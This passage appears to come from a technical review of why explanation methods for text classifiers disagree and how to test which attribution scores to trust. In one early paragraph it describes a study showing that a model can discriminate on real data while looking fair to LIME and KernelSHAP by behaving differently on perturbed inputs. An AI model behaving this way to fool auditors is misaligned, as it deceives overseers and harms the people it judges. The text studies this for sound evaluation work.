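Deleting "was" from "The food was cold" leaves "The food cold". The training data of a classifier trained on complete sentences contains few texts like this, so its output may change because the sentence is odd. The removal score for "was" would then have little to do with the word's role in the original review. LRP and sensitivity analysis avoid this problem because they use the unaltered text.

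Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme case from Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can train a model that discriminates on real data but looks fair when LIME or KernelSHAP explains it. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, and the model behaves differently on inputs that do not look real, so the explanation describes its behaviour on artificial data rather than on actual people.

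This problem affects the Yelp SVM less than a transformer, because a model that averages word vectors cannot detect bad grammar. Removing one word from a long review also barely changes the average, though the change can be much larger in a five-word review, such as the one about overpriced and mediocre food.

If odd texts were a major cause of disagreement, methods that alter the text should agree more with each other than with methods that leave it intact. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of this. The researchers used DeBERTa-v3, a transformer, to sort medical abstracts into five categories without training it for that task. They then applied five explanation methods to one correctly classified abstract from each category.

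SHAP, LIME and occlusion alter the text, while gradient times input and attention times gradient use the original. Occlusion here replaces one token at a time with a neutral placeholder. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top 20 tokens, averaged over the five abstracts.

| | LIME | Occlusion | Gradient × input | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
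| LIME | | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Occlusion | | | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | | | | 0.30 |

SHAP and LIME agreed most, followed by the two gradient methods. SHAP and attention-times-gradient agreed least. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods from the same family agree more with each other.

The evidence that methods from the same family agree more is weak. Occlusion and gradient times input come from different families, yet their similarity of 0.29 is close to the highest value. The three methods that alter the text had an average similarity of 0.27 with each other and 0.26 with the two gradient methods, so whether a method alters the text seems to have made little difference here.

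Five abstracts are also too few to rank the pairs. The similarity between SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, and a different pair of methods agreed most on each abstract. All the averages are well above chance, which would be about 0.05 for abstracts of 200 tokens.

Agreement varied more with the abstract than with the family of methods. Average similarity was 0.33 for an abstract about cancer, where all five methods picked "metastatic", but 0.17 for one in the general conditions category, where no token appeared on all five lists. The model correctly classified only 6% of the abstracts in that category, compared with 75% to 86% in the others. Methods may therefore agree less when a text contains no single decisive word, though one abstract per category is too few to establish this.

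A better way to test the effect of odd texts is to change only how the words are removed. An analyst can delete a word, replace it with a placeholder, or ask a language model for a substitute that fits the sentence. If the word's score is similar all three ways, odd grammar is unlikely to be the reason for it. LLiMe, a variant of LIME, uses a language model to write coherent altered texts, but Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues left it out because it would have required too much computation.

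### Four steps before calling a disagreement substantive

Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for two methods that disagree, consisting of three checks and a rule about reporting:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units.
2. Compare their value functions and references.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a longer run, for example one with more samples.
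4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

The third step can greatly affect the scores from methods that use random samples. Müller and colleagues ran KernelSHAP ten times on the same news texts and measured the average distance between the resulting scores. The distance was in the millions with 100 samples per run, 1.7 with 150, and 0.95 with 300. The software they used defaults to 25 samples, so an analyst who kept the default could easily mistake random error for disagreement with another method. LIME was far more stable, with a distance of 0.05 at 25 samples and 0.01 at 300.

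The Yelp study passes the third step, because none of its three methods relies on random samples. It probably fails the first, because token removal and LRP explained different outputs. It also fails the second, because token removal compares each review with a shorter one, while LRP and sensitivity analysis use only the original. By this standard, the low correlations do not yet count as a substantive disagreement. The procedure also assumes that both methods explain the same model, but token removal and LRP explained different models.

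Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. This seems too strict. In the "mouldy" and "cockroach" example, removal gives each word zero and Shapley values give each 1/2 because the two methods try different combinations of words. They would agree if the words' effects were purely additive. The difference between their scores therefore shows that the model treats the two words as redundant, which a validator may want to know.

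The most useful next step for the Yelp study would be to run token removal on the CNN's raw score and correlate the result with the existing LRP list, so that both methods explain the same output of the same model. If the correlation stayed near 0.65, an analyst could rule out the change of model and output as the main cause of the disagreement and start deleting words in pairs.

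## What low agreement proves and what it does not

Suppose an analyst runs two methods on the same output of the same model, allows for noise, and still finds a low correlation. If both lists of scores are supposed to estimate the same quantity, it follows from simple geometry that low agreement limits how accurate they can be on average, but this does not prove that neither method deserves trust.

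### A ceiling on accuracy

If we knew the true word importances, we could measure a list's accuracy by its correlation with them. A correlation behaves like the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If two lists' arrows each point within 20 degrees of the true list's arrow, they can be at most 40 degrees apart. So two lists that each have an accuracy of 0.94 must have a correlation of at least 0.77 with each other.

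In general, if two lists have accuracies $a$ and $b$, their agreement $r$ satisfies

$$r \ge ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

When the accuracies are equal, the right-hand side becomes $2a^2 - 1$. Rearranging gives

$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

If the accuracies differ, the same expression limits their average, so at least one list's accuracy must be at or below it. If we know one list's accuracy $a$, the other's accuracy $b$ must satisfy $b \le ar + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)}$. The table applies both limits to the evaluation lists in the Yelp study.

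| Methods | Agreement | Highest possible average accuracy | Highest accuracy of one list if the other's is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and LRP | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Removal and sensitivity | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LRP and sensitivity | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These ceilings are fairly high. LRP and sensitivity analysis could both have an accuracy of 0.82 and still have a correlation of only 0.36. They could not both reach 0.95, because two lists that accurate would have a correlation of at least 0.80. Using the noise-corrected correlations instead changes the average ceilings by no more than 0.01.

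The correlation does not show which list is inaccurate. If another test put LRP's accuracy at 0.95, sensitivity analysis's accuracy could be at most 0.63, and the same limit would apply to LRP if sensitivity analysis were the one at 0.95.

Top-$k$ overlap puts a tighter limit on how accurate the two lists can be. The top tens for token removal and LRP share six words. If the true top ten contains $p$ words from one list and $q$ from the other, $p + q$ is at most 16, because only the six shared words can count twice. The lists therefore average at most eight correct words each. If token removal's top ten were entirely right, LRP's would have exactly six right.

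Similar reasoning applies to Kendall's coefficient. If each of two rankings puts 10% of word pairs in the wrong order, the rankings can differ from each other on at most 20% of pairs. More generally, if there are no ties, the average of the two rankings' Kendall coefficients with the correct ranking is at most $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the coefficient between the two rankings.

All these limits assume a single true list. If two methods measure different quantities, as LRP and token removal did in the three-word review, each can measure its own quantity perfectly, no matter how low their correlation is.

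High agreement, by contrast, does not guarantee that either list is accurate, because two methods can share errors. Suppose two lists each have an accuracy of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their agreement is $0.5^2 + (1 - 0.5^2) \times 0.8 = 0.85$. Two lists with an accuracy of 0.8 and unrelated errors have an agreement of only $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so an analyst who chose the pair with higher agreement would choose the less accurate pair.

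### The argument over attention

Researchers have used low agreement to argue against a whole type of explanation. Many text classifiers compute an attention weight for each word, and people often read these weights as importance scores. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. They trained BiLSTMs with attention on several tasks, along with simpler models that process each word's vector separately before attention averages the vectors. The table gives average Kendall coefficients for three of their data sets, with a range where the two classes differed.

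| Data set | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and removal, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to Kendall's coefficient, but point out that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and removal scores. On the BiLSTMs, that correlation was still higher than the one between removal scores and attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This comparison is more informative than a low coefficient alone because it shows how well two methods can agree on the same texts.

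Jain and Wallace also had evidence that did not depend on agreement. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight. They constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output remained 0.01. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that this experiment detaches the weights from the parts of the trained model that compute them.

Jain and Wallace warn that gradients and removal scores are not ground truth either, and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. Some later researchers modified the attention mechanism and nonetheless presented a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients or removal scores as evidence that attention had become more faithful.

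Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) call this practice "agreement as evaluation" in *Order in the Court*, an earlier paper by the group behind *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They asked what would happen if the usual explanation methods had to pass the same test as attention. The table averages Kendall coefficients over five data sets and excludes pairs in which one method builds on the other.

| Model | Usual methods with each other | Usual methods with attention |
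|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On the BiLSTM, attention agreed less with the other methods than they did with each other, as Jain and Wallace had found. On DistilBERT, the usual methods agreed with attention slightly more than with each other, so rejecting attention for low agreement would mean rejecting them too. If each text had one true ranking, an average agreement of 0.11 would limit the methods' average accuracy to about 0.55. Neely and colleagues write that anyone who evaluated the methods by their agreement would have to conclude that at most one of them is near the ideal.

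They reject that conclusion because they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. A ranking summarises only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If the label depends on a contradiction between two words, there may be no fact about which word matters more. They conclude that rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, but not how good they are unless the true ranking is known.

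Others draw different conclusions from disagreement. Pirie writes in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* that inconsistent explanations undermine trust in AI systems, and proposes ways to reconcile them. Sarpong and Commey see disagreement mainly as a sign that methods rest on different assumptions.

Low agreement does not justify distrusting every method, since one of two disagreeing lists could be perfect. "Which words are important?" may have many answers, so two methods could disagree without either being wrong. But "which word, if deleted, would lower the SVM's output most?" has only one answer, apart from ties. If two methods are both meant to estimate that answer, low agreement shows that at least one is a poor estimate. The analyst therefore needs to state the question that the scores are supposed to answer before using a low correlation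 against a method.

### Agreement between unlike methods

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they cannot observe traits such as honesty directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree, since two methods are rarely identical or completely independent.

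One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured several traits in schoolchildren, using both ratings by classmates and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with test scores for courtesy. The low correlations across methods suggest that the 0.74 came largely from how classmates rate each other, such as a tendency to rate popular children highly on everything, rather than from courteous children being honest.

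The same coefficient can be strong or weak evidence that the scores reflect the model, depending on the pair of explanation methods. On the BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues found an average Kendall coefficient of 0.94 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP for long film reviews. Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, so this coefficient is close to a measure of reliability. The coefficient of 0.65 between Integrated Gradients and LIME is better evidence that the scores reflect the model, because LIME does not use gradients.

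On Yelp, the token removal and LRP scores have a correlation of about 0.65, which is more reassuring than it may seem. The two methods use different calculations and were even applied to different models, so they have few obvious sources of shared error.

A correlation between unlike methods can still be misleading, so Campbell and Fiske also ask that two measures of the same trait agree more than measures of different traits obtained with different methods. An analyst could apply this to text by training a second classifier on the same reviews for an unrelated task, such as telling restaurants from hotels. If token removal on the first classifier correlated at 0.5 with LRP on the second, much of the 0.65 would probably come from general properties of the words. If the correlation were close to zero, the 0.65 would be much better evidence about the first classifier. The Yelp study covers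 only one task, so it can't provide this comparison.

Psychologists still use the framework, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes an updated version for its 65th anniversary.

### When agreeing methods carry no information

People sometimes cite a theorem about explanation methods as proof that none of them works. The theorem, from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, is narrower than that. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

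$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range around its current value. Suppose the two possibilities are that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and picks one answer by any rule they like. Let $p$ be the rule's chance of being right for the rising model on which it does worst, and $q$ the same for falling models. The theorem states that

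$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves $p = q = 0.5$, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours.

We can see why from a model with a single input. Suppose its output is 0.6 at the input's current value and averages 0.4 over the baseline. Any complete method must give the input a score of 0.2, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the current value, as long as the outputs further away keep the average at 0.4.

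Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, they can construct a model that has that behaviour and whose feature receives that score from every complete and linear method. On such a model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the same baseline agree exactly about the feature, but their score gives no information about how the output responds near the input.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the family of possible models is rich enough. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the last condition. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proves a different impossibility result, describes the theorem as assuming complex functions with many linear pieces. Although the family of models must be rich, the theorem's counterexamples are very simple, with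 just two linear pieces outside the range of interest.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the plain gradient to determine whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For other questions, they recommend running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* also describes their paper, incorrectly, as offering only negative results without clear suggestions about what to do.

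The theorem does not cover any of the three methods in the Yelp study. Removal scores and squared gradients do not have to add up to any particular total, and LRP scores add up to the output rather than its difference from a baseline. The theorem also does not directly apply to a feature that only records whether a word is present, because such a feature has no range of nearby values.

It also describes the worst case, and a trained model might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of tables or images, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing both at deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.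 The experiments did not include text.

### How data scientists choose

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and found that disagreement between explanation methods is common in practice. They also measured disagreement on text and studied how people resolve it. For the text experiment, they trained an LSTM to sort sentences from news articles into four topics, with about 91% accuracy. They then applied six explanation methods to 7,600 test sentences and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence.

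Gradient times input and the plain gradient shared 61% of their top words on average, compared with about 25% for two random lists. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words held the same position on both lists. Matching exact positions is a strict standard, and random lists would match only about 2% of the time. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP only 0.11.

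The units being scored can greatly affect agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into whole objects and regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of about zero. The units cannot be the only reason for this gap, because the methods also differ, but scoring phrases instead of words might similarly raise agreement on text.

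To study how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether a criminal defendant would be rated as high risk. The researchers chose pairs that disagreed strongly and asked participants which explanation they would rely on.

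Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were more suitable for data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky for a model validator, who might reject an explanation because it looks strange, even when it correctly shows that a complaints classifier relies on an executive's name.

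Fourteen participants said that they encountered disagreement in their daily work. Seven resolved it with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve it. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation reflected the model. The widely quoted figure of 86% who use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

### Voting and averaging

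Analysts can combine methods instead of choosing one, for example by counting a word as important if most methods rank it highly. If three methods each classify a word correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of the methods always make the same errors, the majority always matches those two and is right only 70% of the time. Adding variants of a gradient method to the vote can therefore increase the size of the majority without adding much evidence.

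The Yelp study allows a small test of whether the method that agrees most with the others produces the best list. On the evaluation data, token removal had the highest average correlation with the other two methods (0.58), followed by LRP (0.52) and sensitivity analysis (0.43). In the deletion test, however, LRP's list did the most damage to the classifier, so choosing the method with the highest agreement would have missed the top performer. Sensitivity analysis, which had the lowest agreement, also did worst in the deletion test. This is only a hint that agreement is better at identifying a bad method than a good one, because the test did not control for how common the deleted words were.

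Averaging the scores is another option. Suppose an analyst first rescales two lists so that they have the same mean and spread. The accuracy of their average is then

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are again the accuracies of the two lists and $r$ is their agreement. With an agreement of 0.36, two lists with an accuracy of 0.6 produce an average with an accuracy of 0.73, because many of their errors cancel. If the agreement were 0.9, the average would reach only 0.62. Low agreement can therefore be an advantage if both methods are reasonably good.

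Averaging does worse when one method is much better than the other. With the same agreement of 0.36, lists with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 average to a list with an accuracy of 0.61, well below the better list. At this level of agreement, the average beats the better list only if the weaker one is at least 65% as accurate. An analyst who doesn't know the accuracies can't tell whether averaging will help.

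Pirie tested four ways of combining explanations: selecting the most robust one, taking the mean, taking the median, and taking an average that gave more weight to robust explanations. Robustness here means how consistently an explanation changes with the input when the input changes slightly. Pirie judged the methods by how well their scores accounted for changes in the model's output, and the mean and the weighted average consistently performed best. The summary of this work gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

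An average can also be hard to interpret. For the redundant pair "mouldy" and "cockroach", token removal gives each word a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 1/2. Their average, 1/4, is neither the effect of deleting the word nor its share of the output. Combining lists can hide what a validator is looking for. If an executive's name ranks near the top of one list and far down another, a vote may exclude it and an average may move it to the middle. Some researchers report only top features with the same sign in every method, which would hide such conflicts entirely. A validator should therefore keep the separate lists and investigate the words on which they differ most.

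### Is the outlier usually wrong?

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether the explanation method that differs most from the others is also the most biased. They trained classifiers on artificial texts with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. Each text was a sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order. For each of three such data sets, they trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers performed at about chance level.

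Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked highest in each of 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should pick each of the 20 positions about equally often, but the methods often favoured some positions over others, and their picks differed between seeds by more than random noise could explain. In one experiment, for example, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text.

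They measured two distances for each method, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the distance between the method's choices and an even spread over all positions. Deviation is its average distance from the choices of the other five methods. These are the results for the texts made of full stops and commas:

| Method | BERT, bias | BERT, deviation | ModernBERT, bias | ModernBERT, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
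| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The plain gradient was the most deviant and most biased method on both models. In all six combinations of data set and model, the most deviant method was also the most biased in its choice of position. In four of the six, it was also the most biased towards particular tokens, such as full stops over commas.

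The rest of the table gives a reason not to trust the majority. On BERT, Integrated Gradients was the least biased method but the second most deviant, and on ModernBERT the same was true of LIME. In both cases, discarding the two most deviant methods would have removed both the most biased method and the least biased one.

Part of the main result also follows from geometry. When most methods choose positions fairly evenly, the method furthest from an even spread will usually also be furthest from the other methods. But if most methods shared a strong bias, an unbiased method would be the outlier. The six cases are also not independent, because the plain gradient was the most deviant method in five of them.

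Some of the bias may also come from the classifier rather than the explanation methods. The output of a classifier trained on random labels may still depend more on some positions in the text than on others. An explanation method that scored those positions higher would be faithful to the classifier, even though the positions have nothing to do with the labels. Differences between methods on the same classifier must come from the methods, but a bias they all share could come from the methods or the classifier.

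Kamp and colleagues found a possible example in a second experiment with real English text. They trained the classifiers to detect statements about causes and effects, then tested them on three-sentence texts with the sentences in every possible order. The classifiers were nearly perfect, with F1 scores above 0.98. On BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. This agreement could mean either that BERT relied more on the last sentence or that the methods shared an error. The method that deviated most from the others was again the most biased for causal texts on both models, though most of the biases were small.

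### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Developers can also raise agreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks on three tabular datasets both to predict accurately and to produce a high correlation between plain-gradient and Integrated Gradients scores. They could adjust how much weight the correlation received in training.

On California housing data, the two methods originally put 87% of feature pairs in the same order, and the extra training goal raised this to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, which went from 56% to 79%. Increasing agreement reduced accuracy somewhat, but the networks still predicted better than linear models.

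To check whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative, the researchers added random features unrelated to the outcome. In data on electricity prices, LIME ranked at least one random feature in its top five in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. Random rankings would do so in over 98% of cases. This is reasonable evidence that the scores still carried information, but it shows only that LIME could recognise useless features, not that it ranked the useful ones correctly.

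The new training also made the networks behave more like linear models, on which many explanation methods give similar scores. But that is not enough to explain the result, because another training technique made the networks about equally close to linear and barely improved agreement.

When a bank buys a classifier, high agreement between explanation methods may be a result of how the developer trained it. This could be a benefit if the training made the model simpler to explain. But the agreement would not show that the explanations are faithful, and it could not settle which method was right about the model before that training, because the training changed the model.

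## Tests that can show which scores to trust

An analyst has to run an experiment to find out which of two conflicting lists to trust. Deletion tests change the text, planted-answer tests change the training data, and randomisation tests change the model's weights.

### Deletion curves

A deletion curve shows how far the model's output falls as an analyst removes more and more of the top-scored words. Mor and colleagues define a summary of this curve for global lists. Let $w_1, \ldots, w_k$ be the top words for a class, $S$ the texts that the model assigns to that class, and $d^i$ the text $d$ without any occurrence of the first $i$ words. If $\hat f$ is the probability of the class, the area over the curve is

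$$\text{AOPC}^k = \frac{1}{k+1}\;\underset{d \in S}{\text{avg}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[\hat f(d) - \hat f(d^i)\right]$$

Suppose the average probability is 0.90 for the full texts and falls to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65 after one, two and three deletions. The drops from 0.90 are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, so the area is 0.55/4, or about 0.14. A list scores higher if its most influential words come first, because an early drop counts again at every later step.

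To get a baseline for this number, the analyst should pick a random unlisted word that occurs about as often as each listed word, delete the random words instead, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. If deleting the listed words lowers the classifier's recall by 0.40 and deleting the matched random words lowers it by 0.15 on average, the drop beyond the baseline is 0.25. Matching by frequency matters most for lists with many common words. In *DocXEval*, the words that most often had top scores were mainly stop words such as "the", probably because they are so frequent.

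Deletion tests should use texts that neither trained the model nor produced the scores. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant words have removal scores that differ from zero by 0.04 on average, only by chance. The 50 highest-scoring words will average about 0.1 on the texts that produced the scores and about zero on new texts. An analyst who reuses the original texts will therefore wrongly conclude that these 50 words matter.

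All the lists should also explain the model that classifies the shortened texts, which was not the case in the Yelp study.

Even with these precautions, deletion favours methods that define importance by deletion. If a word occurs once in each of $n$ texts out of $N$, deleting it everywhere lowers the average output by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{removal}_k = \frac{n}{N} \times \text{average removal score}$$

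No method can choose a better first word than the one with the highest sum of removal scores, because the test measures that sum. Removal scores have a smaller advantage if the analyst ranks words by their average score, as Gholizadeh and Zhou did. Removing a word that averages 0.5 in 20 texts lowers the total by 10, while removing one that averages 0.05 in 1,000 texts lowers it by 50.

The same bias affects *DocXEval*, which compared 13 explanation methods. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in the model's output, ranked among the most faithful methods. But the faithfulness measures that removed words did so by replacing them with the same placeholders that occlusion used, which gave occlusion an advantage.

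Shortened texts may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a set of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs with such changes. By this standard, replacing words with a mask is a valid test only for a model trained on masked text.

*DocXEval* offers a practical compromise for other models. It tests each candidate placeholder by replacing a random 10% to 80% of the input with it, then keeps the one that reduces the model's performance least. The reasoning is that every placeholder removes the same information, so a larger drop in performance probably comes from the input looking unusual to the model.

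Zafar and colleagues found that every explanation method they tested beat random deletion, even on classifiers whose top layers had random weights. For BERT on film-review sentences, changing an untrained model's label took about half as many deletions with SHAP scores as with random ones. An untrained model still computes something from its input, and a faithful method should detect what, so this result doesn't discredit SHAP. But it means that a good deletion result is no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

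### Deletion tests on language models

Some researchers use a softer test, in which a word's score sets the probability of keeping it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this test rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words per review, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got 0.132 on the measure of how well the remaining words preserve the model's output, compared with 0.089 for the best established method.

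To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

After the correction, random scores came last on this measure for both Llama and Mistral, another language model. When the test removed the high-scored words instead of keeping them, at least two established methods still did worse than random scores on each model. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average on the removal test, but no method was clearly best at choosing words to keep.

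An analyst can also change the features inside a language model instead of its input text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 internal features and compares the measured effects with global scores. SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. In the linear half of the study, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had the same correlation, 0.26, as expected, because these methods coincide on linear models. The three methods agreed fully there, but their scores were only weakly related to what the features did.

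### Planted answers

No word should have mattered in the classifiers that Kamp and colleagues trained on random labels. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead made certain words decide the label. An explanation method passes this test if it ranks those words first.

They started with three real data sets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added 20% more texts, made by copying existing ones, inserting invented tokens, and setting the label by a rule. They used three rules:

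- One token decides the label.
- One token decides the label, but only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens appear together, and their order decides the label.

They then trained an LSTM and BERT on each mixture. To check that the models had learned the rule, they tested them on texts that all contained planted tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing, which shows that nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label.

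The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the very top, averaged here over the nine combinations of data set and rule. For Integrated Gradients, the results are from whichever reference performed better for each model.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

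In this test, gradient size was close to perfect on BERT but the worst of the four methods on the LSTM. Gradient times input, a close relative of LRP, did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Within one text, gradient size ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis, which came last in the Yelp deletion test. So a method's record on one type of model is a poor reason to trust it on another.

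The settings mattered as much as the method. When Bastings and colleagues pooled BERT's gradients by taking their mean instead of their size, the share of planted tokens found fell from 0.98 to 0.42. The planted rule also mattered: on the LSTM, gradient times input found a single planted token every time, but it found only 35% of the tokens on full film reviews with a rule that needed a second token. A test should therefore include the kind of pattern the user is concerned about, not just the easiest one.

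These results come from one training run per model, and the planted tokens fully determined the label. In a real classifier, a customer's name might shift the probability only slightly, which would be harder to detect. The study also scored tokens within each text. To test a global list, an analyst can plant a word in the same way, combine its local scores as usual, and check its rank in the list.

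Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested importance scores on five language models, using questions where a model's answer shows which source it relied on. They asked factual questions and supplied a passage with a false answer, such as one that places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on what it learned in training. The researchers then measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used.

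Token removal, with a placeholder for the missing word, reduced it by about 20% in a typical case. Integrated Gradients and attention weights reduced it by only about 9%, although both had scored well on deletion-style tests. With two long passages, token removal and Integrated Gradients tended to score the later one higher, regardless of which one the model had used, and the attention-based methods scored the earlier one higher. The best method overall, which Sun and colleagues had adapted for the task, finds the attention head that most supports the answer and uses that head's weights as scores.

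### Simulations with known effects

With artificial data, researchers can know every feature's effect instead of just one. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated tables in which the outcome is a sum of separate effects plus noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, g(X_1) + \cdots + \beta_p\, g(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

Each feature's true contribution is $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$, where the function $g$ sets the shape of the effect and the weight $\beta_j$ sets its strength. Neural networks were trained on the tables, and each feature's scores were correlated with its true contributions across 1,000 test rows.

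Methods that compare the input with an average input, including those based on Shapley values, had consistently high correlations. LRP and gradient times input did well when the effects were linear but worse when they were nonlinear. Plain gradients had correlations scattered around zero for numerical features, so they were useless for measuring local contributions.

A second test measured how well the scores separated the 10 features that affected the outcome from the 10 that did not. In each row, Koenen and Wright ranked the features by the absolute value of their scores and compared the top ten with the features that affected the outcome. In this test, plain gradients were nearly perfect when the effects were linear. A Shapley-based version of DeepLIFT was the most reliable across all conditions.

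The reversal makes sense. Suppose the output is three times a feature's value, and that value is 0.01 in one row. The feature contributes only 0.03 to that prediction, so a method that measures contributions correctly gives it a tiny score and may rank it below an irrelevant feature whose score is noisy. A gradient method always marks the feature as important because the slope is 3 in every row. If sensitivity analysis and LRP disagree, each may therefore be better for answering a different question.

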